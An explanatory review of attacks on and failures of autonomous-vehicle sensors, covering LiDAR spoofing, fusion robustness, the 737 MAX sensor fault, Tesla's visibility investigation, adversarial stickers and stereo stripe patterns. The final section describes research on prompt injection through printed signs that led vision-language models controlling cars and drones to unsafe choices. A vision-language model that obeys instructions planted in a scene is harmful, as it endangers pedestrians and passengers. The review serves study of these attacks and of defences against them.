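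Suppose a robot on a track has two position sensors and one speed sensor, and one of the three may be false. The position sensors read 100 and 130 metres, the speed sensor reads 5 metres per second, and both position readings increase by 5 metres every second. One of the position sensors must be wrong, but the speed reading is consistent with both, so it can't show which. This follows from the theorem, because removing both position sensors leaves only the speed, which does not reveal where the robot is. Replacing the speed sensor with a third position sensor would solve the problem, since any one of the three could determine both position and speed over time.

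Recovery is therefore impossible if the attacker controls half or more of the sensors. Checking the condition can take a lot of computing, because with 20 sensors and three possibly false, there are 38,760 ways to remove six. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the theorem concerns exact recovery without noise. Real sensors are noisy, so even a system that meets the condition can recover its state only approximately.

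*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a simpler method for sensors that measure the same quantity. If up to q of N sensors may give false readings, the method takes every group of N − q sensors and measures how far each reading is from the group's average. For readings of 20, 21 and 31 metres with one possibly false, the pair 20 and 21 is closest to its average, which is 20.5 metres. The method needs N − 2q to be at least 1 so that every group contains at least one accurate sensor, which means that a group whose readings are close together cannot be far from the true value.

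All of these methods need a limit on the number of false sensors. If two of the three wall sensors could be false, the wall might be 31 metres away, with the other two sensors wrong in the same way. Setting f to 2 in Marzullo's method gives [19, 32], which contains the true distance if at least one sensor is correct but is too wide to be much use. The limit must be based on knowledge of the hardware and the attacker, such as whether one laser can reach two sensors. It must also allow for common-cause failures, such as a power fault that disables several sensors at once.

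### Occlusion and motion

A system can sometimes detect a false reading with only one sensor, because some false readings are physically impossible. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) investigated why attackers could fake a nearby car with only 60 points when a real one produces about 2,000. They traced this to occlusion, in which one object blocks the view of another. The models had learned to recognise mostly hidden cars, which produce few points, but they also reported a car from equally few points when nothing was in the way. By copying the points of partly hidden cars, the team placed phantom cars directly ahead with about 80 percent success across three model designs.

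The CARLO defence checks whether laser beams seem to pass through a detected car. A real car blocks most of the beams that hit it, so there should be little empty space inside its outline and few points behind it. CARLO cut the average success rate of the attacks to 5.5 percent. A redesigned detection model that makes more use of the LiDAR's viewpoint cut the rate to 2.3 percent.

The tests covered phantoms five to eight metres ahead with at most 200 false points. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that CARLO barely reduced the success of phantoms 30 metres away. Fewer beams reach a car at that distance, so a phantom differs less from a real car. They also made CARLO reject a real car as a phantom by placing false points behind it, as if beams had passed through. With at most 200 false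 points, this could work more than 40 percent of the time on cars 50 metres away. A safer design might mark a suspicious car as uncertain instead of deleting it, although the planning software would still need a way to respond.

The same researchers tested ShadowCatcher, a defence that looks for abnormal shadows behind detected objects, and got weaker results than its designers had reported. They attribute the difference to the original evaluation, which tuned its settings on the test data and used the true positions of objects, whereas a real car has only its own detections.

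Motion provides another check. A roadside laser can change a LiDAR's readings but not those of the car's inertial sensors. The defence in *D-SLAMSpoof* estimates the vehicle's movement separately from the LiDAR and from the inertial sensors, then combines the differences in direction and speed:

D = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error

The weights, w₁ and w₂, are set in advance. If D exceeds a threshold, the system stops using the LiDAR position and relies on the inertial sensors until the attack ends. This works only temporarily, because small errors in inertial measurements accumulate.

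In simulation, 96 percent of the system's alarms were real, and it caught 97 percent of attacks. The share of real alarms would be much lower on an ordinary road, because the researchers had placed spoofers along the test courses. If half the measurements in the simulation were under attack, then about 4 percent of the others set off false alarms. At that rate, if only one measurement in 10,000 were under attack, about one alarm in 400 would be real. The researchers also tuned the weights on simulated courses, and they say that choosing weights for an unknown route remains difficult.

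Two of the three programs that Nagata and colleagues attacked already combined LiDAR with inertial data. In an indoor test with real equipment, the attack still succeeded nearly every time on all three. Combining the data into one estimate did not protect those two programs, but the simulations suggest that keeping two separate estimates and comparing them can. *SLAMSpoof* (2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, tested three LiDAR-only programs outdoors on a real vehicle. Spoofing caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

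### Adding a second LiDAR or a camera

A second LiDAR can replace points that an attacker removes from the first. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation of Tokyo's Shinjuku district, comparing cars with one, two and three LiDARs under two kinds of attack. The first attack moved up to 400 of an object's points by one to three metres, and the second deleted every point across up to 40 degrees of the view.

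The strongest version of the first attack had a success rate for hiding cars that was about 75 percent lower with two LiDARs than with one, and about 83 percent lower with three. Under this attack, the system detected about 30 percent of cars with one LiDAR and more than 99 percent with two or three. The second attack's success rate fell by about 65 percent with two LiDARs and 83 percent with three.

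The results for pedestrians are much weaker evidence. The study reports reductions of 55 to 100 percent in attack success, but the system with one LiDAR missed more than 95 percent of pedestrians even without an attack. The researchers think the detection model was poorly suited to the simulated people.

The attacker in this study also targeted only one LiDAR. In the two-LiDAR design, the sensors sat about seven centimetres apart, so a wide enough beam might reach both. The driving software simply merged all the points into one cloud. Merging helps when an attacker removes points from one LiDAR, because the other still supplies some. But it does not remove false points, so a phantom in one LiDAR's data would remain in the merged cloud. To catch it, the software would have to detect that only one LiDAR had recorded it.

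A camera is harder to deceive with the same laser, because the false LiDAR points match nothing in the camera image. When Hallyburton and colleagues placed phantom cars without regard to the camera, the attack generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against three of the camera-LiDAR detection models they tested. A fourth model, EPNET, remained vulnerable, probably because nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

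The researchers then found a way to add false LiDAR points that stay consistent with the camera data. A single camera shows the direction of a car but does not measure its distance. If a real car is 25 metres ahead, the attacker can add LiDAR points seven metres behind it along the same line of sight. These points line up with the car in the image, so the detection model may combine the two into a car at the wrong distance. In one example, 20 false points were enough, even though the real car had 238. A random cluster of points worked about as well as one shaped like a car.

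The team called this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that corresponds to a box in the camera image. They simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detection models and also attacked Baidu Apollo in a driving simulator. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one choice of distance and number of points produced a false car. At 35 metres, suitable choices also hid about half of the real cars from every model except EPNET. These figures assume the attacker finds the right settings, so an attacker on the road would probably succeed less often. Physical tests on a VLP-16 showed that a spoofer could place points at chosen distances behind a car, but no test had both the spoofer and the target moving.

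Two sensors can check each other only on what both measure. In the frustum attack, the camera confirms a car in that direction but provides little evidence about how far away it is. A pair of cameras or a radar would measure the distance independently. An attacker would then have to deceive that sensor too, or find an object that misleads several at once. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which both a camera model and a LiDAR model failed to detect a specially shaped object.

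A more recent test shows that combining sensors can fail even when every reading is accurate. Zhang and colleagues gave BEVFusion, a widely used camera-LiDAR detection model, camera images paired with LiDAR data delayed by one second. The model missed a vehicle only ten metres ahead. At 60 km/h a car travels about 17 metres in a second, so the images and the LiDAR data no longer showed the same scene. The example used recorded driving data and does not show how often such a failure would happen, but previous studies have delayed processing by more than eight seconds.

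### Whether more sensors make a car safer

Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras for automated driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that LiDAR and radar reduce safety because the software has to choose which sensor to use when they conflict with the cameras.

The argument has some force when there are only two sensors. Suppose each misses a real pedestrian 1 percent of the time and reports a pedestrian on an empty road 1 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The combined error rates depend on the rule for resolving conflicts:

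| Rule for reporting a pedestrian | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian reported |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two sensors, both must detect | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two must detect | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If a car with two sensors brakes whenever either one detects something, it will miss far fewer real obstacles but brake about twice as often for objects that aren't there, which can cause rear-end collisions. If it brakes only when both detect something, it will make far fewer false stops but miss about twice as many real obstacles, so it will hit more pedestrians. A third sensor reduces both errors, but only to the extent that the sensors fail independently.

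Removing one of two conflicting sensors ends the conflict without correcting the error that caused it. If a camera misses a pedestrian at night whom LiDAR would have detected, a car with only the camera gets no warning. Several cameras can check one another, but darkness and glare may affect them all.

One clear advantage of a camera-only car is that attackers can't make it detect phantom cars by spoofing LiDAR. Each added sensor gives attackers another target, and a poor method of combining readings may let one false sensor determine the result. The frustum attack and the delayed LiDAR data are both examples. But the multi-LiDAR tests support redundancy, as does the failure of simple phantoms against most camera-LiDAR models. None of these studies compares the crash rates of cars with and without LiDAR. On balance, the evidence favours more sensors with a good rule for handling conflicts,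 and Musk's argument is strongest against a car that lacks such a rule.

### From a false reading to hard braking

A false detection is dangerous only if it changes what the vehicle does. To trace how that happens, Zhang and colleagues drew an error-propagation graph for each attack in their review. The points in a graph represent the physical attack, such as a laser aimed at a LiDAR; errors inside the software, such as detecting a car that isn't there; and physical consequences, such as hard braking or a collision. Each arrow between points has a condition that must hold for the error to pass along it.

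Each point also has ratings for properties such as how precisely the attacker controls the error, how consistently it lasts from frame to frame, and how close it is to the vehicle. Simple rules update the ratings along the way. An attack that succeeds in less than 90 percent of frames can receive at most a medium rating for continuity. Even at 90 percent, the chance of success in ten frames in a row is only

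0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The next stage, software that tracks objects from frame to frame, may raise the rating again because it can keep tracking a false object through short gaps.

One of the graphs shows two routes by which the false car from the first section can make a real car brake hard. In the shorter route, false LiDAR points are combined with camera data and go straight to the planning software, but the false car must be at close range. The longer route also passes through the tracking and prediction software, so a false car at medium distance is enough if the attacker can keep it moving believably over many frames.

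Few studies have tested whether attacks survive this whole process. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the review, researchers had evaluated only four on systems that combine several sensors. The success rates of the other 55 may therefore overstate the danger to a real vehicle. But combining sensors might not have stopped those attacks, since the frustum attack was designed to get past that defence.

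Attackers also tend to know less and control less on a real road than in a laboratory. One proposed attack uses GPS spoofing to distort LiDAR data, but choosing the right distortion requires the victim's own LiDAR data, which a remote attacker would probably not have. Other attacks work only if the error lasts, and in one study, misleading the prediction software for six frames was much harder than for one.

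Ordinary software design can block an attack by accident. Baidu Apollo uses its neural prediction model only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mainly on the lanes. It also makes no prediction for an object that isn't moving fast enough. That would defeat an attack in which objects placed around a parked car made a simpler system predict that the car was about to pull out.

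Other design choices make small errors worse. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues made a nearby car's label alternate between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracking software started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and, after half a second, discarded the car's original track and history. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the system made no prediction for the car. In another example, an error of less than a metre in a self-driving vehicle's estimate of its own position shifted the apparent paths of all the other vehicles. The software then wrongly predicted that one of them would accelerate towards the self-driving vehicle.

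To make the graphs more reliable, two experts drew each one separately and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen researchers in vehicle security also reviewed graphs of papers that they had written or knew well. At least 90 percent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy, but only 53 percent approved of how they represented uncertainty. The graphs show how an attack could reach the brakes, but not how likely that is. They are also designed for systems with separate software for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, so they do not cover those in which one model converts sensor readings directly into steering and braking.

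## Sensors that fail without an attacker

A loose cable, a muddy lens or a patch of fog can break the link between a scene and a reading as thoroughly as a laser can. How easily software or a driver can catch such a failure depends mostly on what happens to the reading:

| What the reading does | Example of a cause | How easy it is to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | A broken connector cuts a camera's power | Easy if the data stop, harder if they keep coming but are empty |
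| Freezes | Faulty electronics keep resending an old frame | Easy on the move, hard at a standstill |
| Becomes noisy | Fog scatters a LiDAR's light back at it | Usually easy |
| Drifts | An inertial sensor warms up and its zero point shifts | Hard, because each step is small |
| Stays plausible but wrong | A knock turns a camera on its mount | Hardest |

Dirt and glare can cause more than one kind of failure. Mud over the whole lens blacks out the picture, while a thin film of dust only lowers the contrast. A low sun can turn part of the image white and leave the rest usable.

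Empty data are harder to interpret than missing data. If a LiDAR loses power, its scans stop arriving, and the software can detect this within a fraction of a second. If dirt covers part of its window, the scans arrive on time but contain no points in that direction, just as they would if that part faced open sky. A frozen camera can also look like a working one if the faulty part gives each old frame a new timestamp. Software can detect this by comparing frames, because noise makes any two real pictures differ slightly, even when the scene is motionless.

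A slow drift gets past residual tests in the same way as the slow spoofing attack in the previous section. A misaligned camera can be even harder to detect. If a knock turns it by half a degree, an object 80 metres away appears 70 centimetres to one side of its true position, but the picture is sharp, the noise is normal and everything in it moves as it should. Software can detect the error only by comparing the picture with another reference, such as LiDAR data or a landmark with a known position.

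### The angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX

Wrong readings from a single sensor on each aircraft contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that angle is too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing had added software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the angle appeared too large.

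According to the US House Transportation Committee (2020), the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor triggered MCAS in both 737 MAX crashes. The aircraft has two of these sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to use only one at a time. On the Ethiopian flight, the nose pitched down four times without any command from the crew (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*). The crew could not recover from the fourth, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after takeoff.

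The Lion Air sensor gave plausible but wrong readings. It was a repaired replacement with an error of 21 degrees, which the airline's maintenance team did not detect, according to Bellamy (2019). Fortune (2018) reported that the captain's sensor read more than 20 degrees higher than the copilot's. An alert should have warned the pilots of the disagreement, but it wasn't working, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* by AirlineRatings.

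Two sensors that disagree cannot show which of them is wrong. MCAS didn't need to know, though, because the software could have stopped pushing the nose down whenever they disagreed. Other instruments could also have helped to identify the faulty sensor. In steady flight with the wings level,

angle of attack ≈ angle of the nose − angle of climb

If the nose points up 15 degrees and the aircraft climbs at an angle of 10 degrees, the angle of attack is about 5 degrees. A sensor that reads 21 degrees too high would show 26.

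The official accounts differ on whether the design broke the rules. The House committee said that relying on one sensor contradicted a US Federal Aviation Administration requirement. The Indonesian investigators, whose findings World of Aviation reproduces, said the design met all certification requirements, but only because of incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit. In both accounts, the design was safe only if the crew recognised and corrected a sensor fault within minutes.

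### What a fusion model does with a missing input

In the 737 MAX, engineers decided which sensor the software would use. In a trained fusion model, millions of numerical weights determine how much the model depends on each sensor, so that dependence is harder to see. According to *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), most camera-LiDAR models convert both sensors' readings into grids that map the road from above. A network merges the grids and finds objects in the result.

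Imagine a much simpler model that gives each spot on the map a score:

score = 0.3 × C + 0.7 × L

C is 1 if the camera data suggest a car at that spot and 0 otherwise, and L is the same for the LiDAR. The model reports a car if the score is above 0.5. Training gave the LiDAR the larger weight because its distances were more accurate in the training data.

When both sensors work, a real car scores 1. If the LiDAR fails and the software fills its grid with zeros, the car scores only 0.3 and the model misses it, even though the camera image shows it clearly. The formula can't account for this failure because L = 0 stands for both "no car" and "no data". If the LiDAR instead freezes on an old scan, a spot that a car has just left scores 0.7, and the model reports a car that is no longer there.

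A real network could learn to recognise the signs of a broken sensor, but only if its training included broken sensors. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) blames this dependence between sensors for the large losses in accuracy that fusion models suffer when one fails. (Some chatbots go further and describe an image that failed to upload, which a later section covers.)

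### Robustness tests of camera-LiDAR models

Researchers usually test these models by damaging recorded driving data, such as nuScenes, in software. For example, they simulate fog, blur images, or remove entire cameras or some of the LiDAR beams. The main measure is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a model finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to how accurately the model estimates the position, size, direction, speed and state of the objects it finds.

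*MambaFusion* (2026) gives results for the complete loss of one type of sensor:

| Sensor lost | Loss in mAP | Loss in NDS |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| LiDAR | 32.7% | 20.3% |

These losses are relative to the same model with every sensor working. If it scored 70 on mAP, for example, it would score about 47 without LiDAR. NDS falls less, partly because half of it is calculated only from objects the model detected.

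The paper says that the model preserves "essential safety margins" after such a failure, but the test can't establish that, because an average over thousands of objects doesn't show whether the model missed a distant parked car or a pedestrian directly ahead. The nuScenes detection test also understates how much losing the cameras would matter on the road, since it doesn't cover traffic lights and a LiDAR cannot tell red from green.

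Partial failures are probably more common than complete ones. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) tested a LiDAR with a narrowed field of view, and separately, randomly removed half of the points on objects to imitate poorly reflecting surfaces or a badly degraded sensor. In the paper's example scenes, the standard model, BEVFusion, performed poorly where LiDAR data were missing, while the new model, ReliFusion, detected the objects from the camera images. Such scenes are weak evidence because researchers choose which ones to print.

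### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to remove inputs at random during training, so that the model learns to work without them. *MambaFusion* did this with a probability of 15 percent. In the simplified model above, such training might bring both weights to 0.6, so that either sensor alone would be enough to report a car. But a false car in either sensor would also be enough, as with the either-sensor braking rule in the previous section.

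Another approach is to give the model separate decoders for different sensor inputs. MoME, the model in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, has one for camera data, one for LiDAR data and one for both together. For each possible object, a selector picks a decoder based on the quality of the data. *SARFusion* (2026) also accounts for conditions across the whole scene.

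Engineers can also add a correction stage to an existing detector. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adjusts the merged grid before the model detects objects in it. The stage adds only 3.3 million parameters. It improved accuracy by 4.4 percent in low light and by 1.2 percent with cameras missing, though the second gain is small compared with the losses in the *MambaFusion* test.

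Software can also weight each sensor by its estimated uncertainty. Suppose a camera puts a car at 40 metres with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and a LiDAR puts it at 30 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard way to combine them divides each distance by its variance:

distance = (40/4² + 30/0.1²) / (1/4² + 1/0.1²) ≈ 30.0 m

The camera has almost no influence on the combined estimate, which is sensible if the LiDAR is working. If a timing fault has made the LiDAR wrong by 10 metres, the software has given nearly all the weight to the faulty sensor. Raising the LiDAR's standard deviation to 10 metres would move the estimate to 38.6 metres, but something has to detect the fault first. A model that learned to estimate uncertainty from foggy or noisy data may assign low uncertainty to a clean reading that is wrong.

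A health monitor checks each sensor for signs of trouble, such as late data, repeated frames or low contrast. When it finds a problem, the system can slow down, stop or hand control to a driver. Handing over takes time and distance. Suppose a car enters fog at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the monitor needs one second to recognise the fog and warn the driver, and the driver needs another 2.5 seconds to react. If the brakes take off 6 metres per second every second, the car travels

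30 × 3.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 105 + 75 = 180 m

before it stops. If the driver can see only 100 metres, the warning is too late for a stopped lorry that is just coming into view. With the same delays, the car would have to enter the fog at about 70 km/h or less to stop in time. Slowing down at the first hint of fog solves that problem but causes needless braking whenever the monitor is wrong.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

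Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that depends on this kind of handover, so the driver must be ready to take over. When Tesla began moving to cameras alone, it added software to detect degraded visibility. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating whether FSD copes with glare, fog and airborne dust, and whether it warns drivers in time.

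In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis concluded that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

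NHTSA has not concluded that the software is defective, and nobody can calculate a crash rate from nine crashes without the distance driven. The agency believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, so the true number may be higher. But the pattern fits a basic problem with a car that has only cameras, which is that the software has to assess from the pictures whether the pictures are good enough. Dust in front of an empty road can look much like dust in front of a lorry. A radar would give a separate check, since its longer waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does.

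NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks how long each stage of a warning takes, from when the obstruction comes into view to when FSD switches off. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking made the software miss more genuine cases. Drivers may take longer to notice a quieter alert, even though it makes false alarms less annoying.

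Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including the one about false detections. The investigation was apparently still open in mid-October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it as under way.

### Failures that two sensors share

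A second sensor helps much less if the same event can disable both. Suppose each of two sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given trip. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose 5 percent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply. The chance of a joint failure becomes

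0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005

or about 5 in a million, which is 500 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the shared cause. A third sensor on the same power supply would barely reduce it, and neither would making the independent failures rarer. To bring the shared part down to 1 in 100 million, engineers would have to cut the shared failures from 5 percent of the total to 0.01 percent.

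The 5 percent is an assumption, and real figures are hard to obtain because joint failures are rare. They can also arise without any shared part. Suppose one trip in 1,000 runs into thick fog, each sensor has a 10 percent chance of failing in it, and neither ever fails otherwise. Each sensor still fails on 1 trip in 10,000. The chance that both fail is

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. That is 1,000 times the independent figure, even though within the fog one sensor's failure has no effect on the other's. Two sensors of different types, such as a camera and a radar, are less likely to have the same bad days.

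### Why fault tests do not cover attacks

Random faults are not aimed at a model's weak points, but attacks can be. Suppose a model copes with all but one in 10,000 patterns of damage. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the bad patterns is

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90

so the model will probably get a perfect score. An attacker who finds one of the bad patterns can use it every time.

The amount of corrupted data is also a poor guide to its effect on the model. Removing half of a car's LiDAR points at random, as in the ReliFusion test, leaves fewer points but preserves the car's shape. The frustum attack from the previous section can fool a model by changing far fewer points, because the attacker chooses where to put them. *SARFusion* observes that many robust fusion methods focus on corruptions their designers defined in advance, but an attacker has no reason to use only those.

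Some of the remedies for faults could help an attacker. If a model switches to whichever sensor has the cleaner data, an attacker could blind the camera and feed the LiDAR false data that looks clean. If a car stops whenever a sensor degrades, anyone with a jammer can stop it. The common-cause figure of 5 in a million doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker with enough equipment can deliberately disable both sensors at once.

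Defences against attackers can likewise miss ordinary faults. A camera with mud on its lens still signs its pictures, and a LiDAR with a bent mount still receives echoes that match its random pulses.

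## Patterns and written words that mislead a model with working sensors

Stickers on a stop sign can keep a model from recognizing it, even when the camera photographs the sign and stickers accurately. The tests in the earlier sections don't detect the problem, because the sensor works. The picture carries a valid signature, contains the camera's normal noise and shows any test signal.

An attacker can mislead a model with working sensors by using a pattern that looks like decoration to a person. If the model can read, written words may be enough.

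### Patterns that work from many viewpoints

An image model is in effect a very long formula whose inputs are pixel values. Changing the right pixels can shift its output from "stop sign" to something else, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes shift the output most. The attacker can alter any pixel in a digital image, but on a road they can only put up something printed, which the camera will see from many distances and angles and in changing light.

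The attacker therefore looks for a pattern that works well on average. If P is the pattern and v is one combination of distance, angle and lighting, the search is for the P that maximises

average over v of error(m(scene with P, seen under v))

where m is the model. A program pastes a rough pattern into many images, works out how each part of the pattern affects the average error, adjusts it and repeats. Suppose one pattern fools the model every time at 10 metres but never at the nine other distances in the test, while another fools it 60 percent of the time at all ten. Their averages are 10 and 60 percent, so the search favours the pattern that is never certain to work.

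Few attackers have a copy of the model in the car they want to fool, so they usually develop the pattern on a public model and hope it also works on the car's. Researchers call this a transfer attack. It can succeed because models trained on similar pictures often rely on similar features.

### Traffic signs and cars that remember them

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. For years afterwards, most researchers tested their attacks only on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues used stickers made by three published methods to try to hide signs from four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They developed the stickers on two public sign-recognition models. One car recognised stop signs,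 two recognised speed-limit signs and one recognised both, so there were 30 combinations of method, public model, car and sign type. The team drove towards each sign three times at 5 mph, in daylight, on the roof of a car park.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect. In the other two, both involving the same car, they hid a stop sign on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer attacks in the papers that introduced the methods. Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. But failure in 28 combinations makes it very unlikely that the methods work half the time on these cars in general.

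Wang and colleagues then found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and drove the car past the spot. These three cars behaved as if the sign were still there, and cleared it from memory only after passing the spot.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed during the whole approach, since one clear look is enough for the car to store the sign. To plant a false sign, it has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability f_i. Then

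chance of hiding a real sign = f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_m)

If an attack has a 50 percent chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding succeeds about 3 percent of the time because it must work in all five, while planting succeeds about 97 percent of the time because it needs to work in only one. The usual measure, an average over camera frames, would give 50 percent for both. One of the three methods hid a stop sign in 56.8 percent of frames, even when the attacker had the model itself. But it worked only 10 percent of the time between 5 and 10 metres, and its estimated success rate against a car with a memory was 6.6 percent.

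The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which is doubtful because a sticker that fails at 15 metres will probably fail at 14 too. Hiding a sign is therefore probably somewhat easier than calculated, and planting a false one somewhat harder. On the real cars, the team tested only whether signs could be hidden, so the high figures for false signs come from calculation and academic models.

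Memory of stop signs also can't be the only reason the attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were on a car that has it. Still, a car with this memory faces the same trade-off as the LiDAR models that were hard to blind but easy to fool.

### Stripes that change the apparent distance

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts:

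distance = focal length × gap between lenses / shift

Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels and the lenses are 12 centimetres apart. An object 7 metres away then shifts by 12 pixels between the two images. The software finds that shift by taking a small piece of the left image and searching the same row of the right image for the best match.

Repeating patterns make several matches look equally good. If the object has vertical stripes 4 centimetres apart, the stripes are 4 pixels apart in each image. A piece that matches at a shift of 12 pixels also matches at 8 and 16, which correspond to distances of 10.5 and 5.25 metres.

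Repetition alone may not be enough to mislead a model. In a test described in *DepthVanish* (2025), the model estimated the distance to a small patch with a simple repeating pattern as 7.1 metres, when the patch was 7 metres away. The model may have used the edges of the patch and the area around it, which match in only one way.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that simple repeating patterns can give an attacker fine control over the distance a stereo camera measures. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample an image into pixels and correct it for calibration. These steps presumably alter fine stripes slightly differently in the two images, so a false match can score a little better than the true one.

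The attack worked on two standard matching programs, three trained models, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, it could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. (Projected light can also produce false matches. In *DoubleStar* (2021), software mistook two separate lights for one object and reported an obstacle close by.)

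In the driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of the car seem closer than it was. The tests at up to 40 km/h took place in a simulator. Making an obstacle seem farther away is probably more dangerous, since a car might brake too late, but the braking test shows only the opposite error.

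Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that the same confusion can arise without an attacker, for example from a striped fence.

The proposed defence compares the scores of the competing matches. An ordinary surface might give scores of 0.95 for the best match and 0.40 for the next, while stripes might give 0.95 and 0.94. When the scores are nearly tied, the software can reject both rather than risk choosing the wrong one. For trained models, the defence instead changes how the models respond to repeating patterns. If the software discards a distance without a replacement, the planning software must treat the gap as unknown rather than as open road.

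### Reading a sign as an instruction

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. It converts both into lists of numbers of the same kind and processes them together, so the words on a poster can influence the answer in much the same way as the operator's words. Planting words for a model to treat as instructions is called prompt injection. OpenAI has acknowledged that such attacks can probably never be ruled out completely, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

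A robot can't simply ignore writing, because road signs and exit signs tell it things it needs to know. The difficulty is deciding which words deserve to be believed or obeyed. (Some models also rely on text at the expense of the rest of the image, which the next section covers.)

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on systems that use vision-language models to control vehicles. One program proposed wordings and learned from the failures, and another searched for the best combination of wording and colours. The attacker could send questions to the model but not see inside it.

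In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs, and the sign was on the dangerous one. In the driving task, which used a system called DriveLM, the sign told the car to do something unsafe, such as turning while pedestrians were crossing. In the tracking task, a drone program called CloudTrack was searching for a police car, and the sign put the police department's name on an ordinary one. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, for images that the search had not used:

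| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

All of these signs were digital. The driving images were real recordings with a sign added by computer, and the other images came from simulators. Even without a sign, InternVL gave the unsafe driving answer a third of the time, and the sign added only about 18 percentage points. In a separate simulation that included the flight itself, the drone chose the dangerous roof over the safer one in 92 percent of runs with the sign and in none without it.

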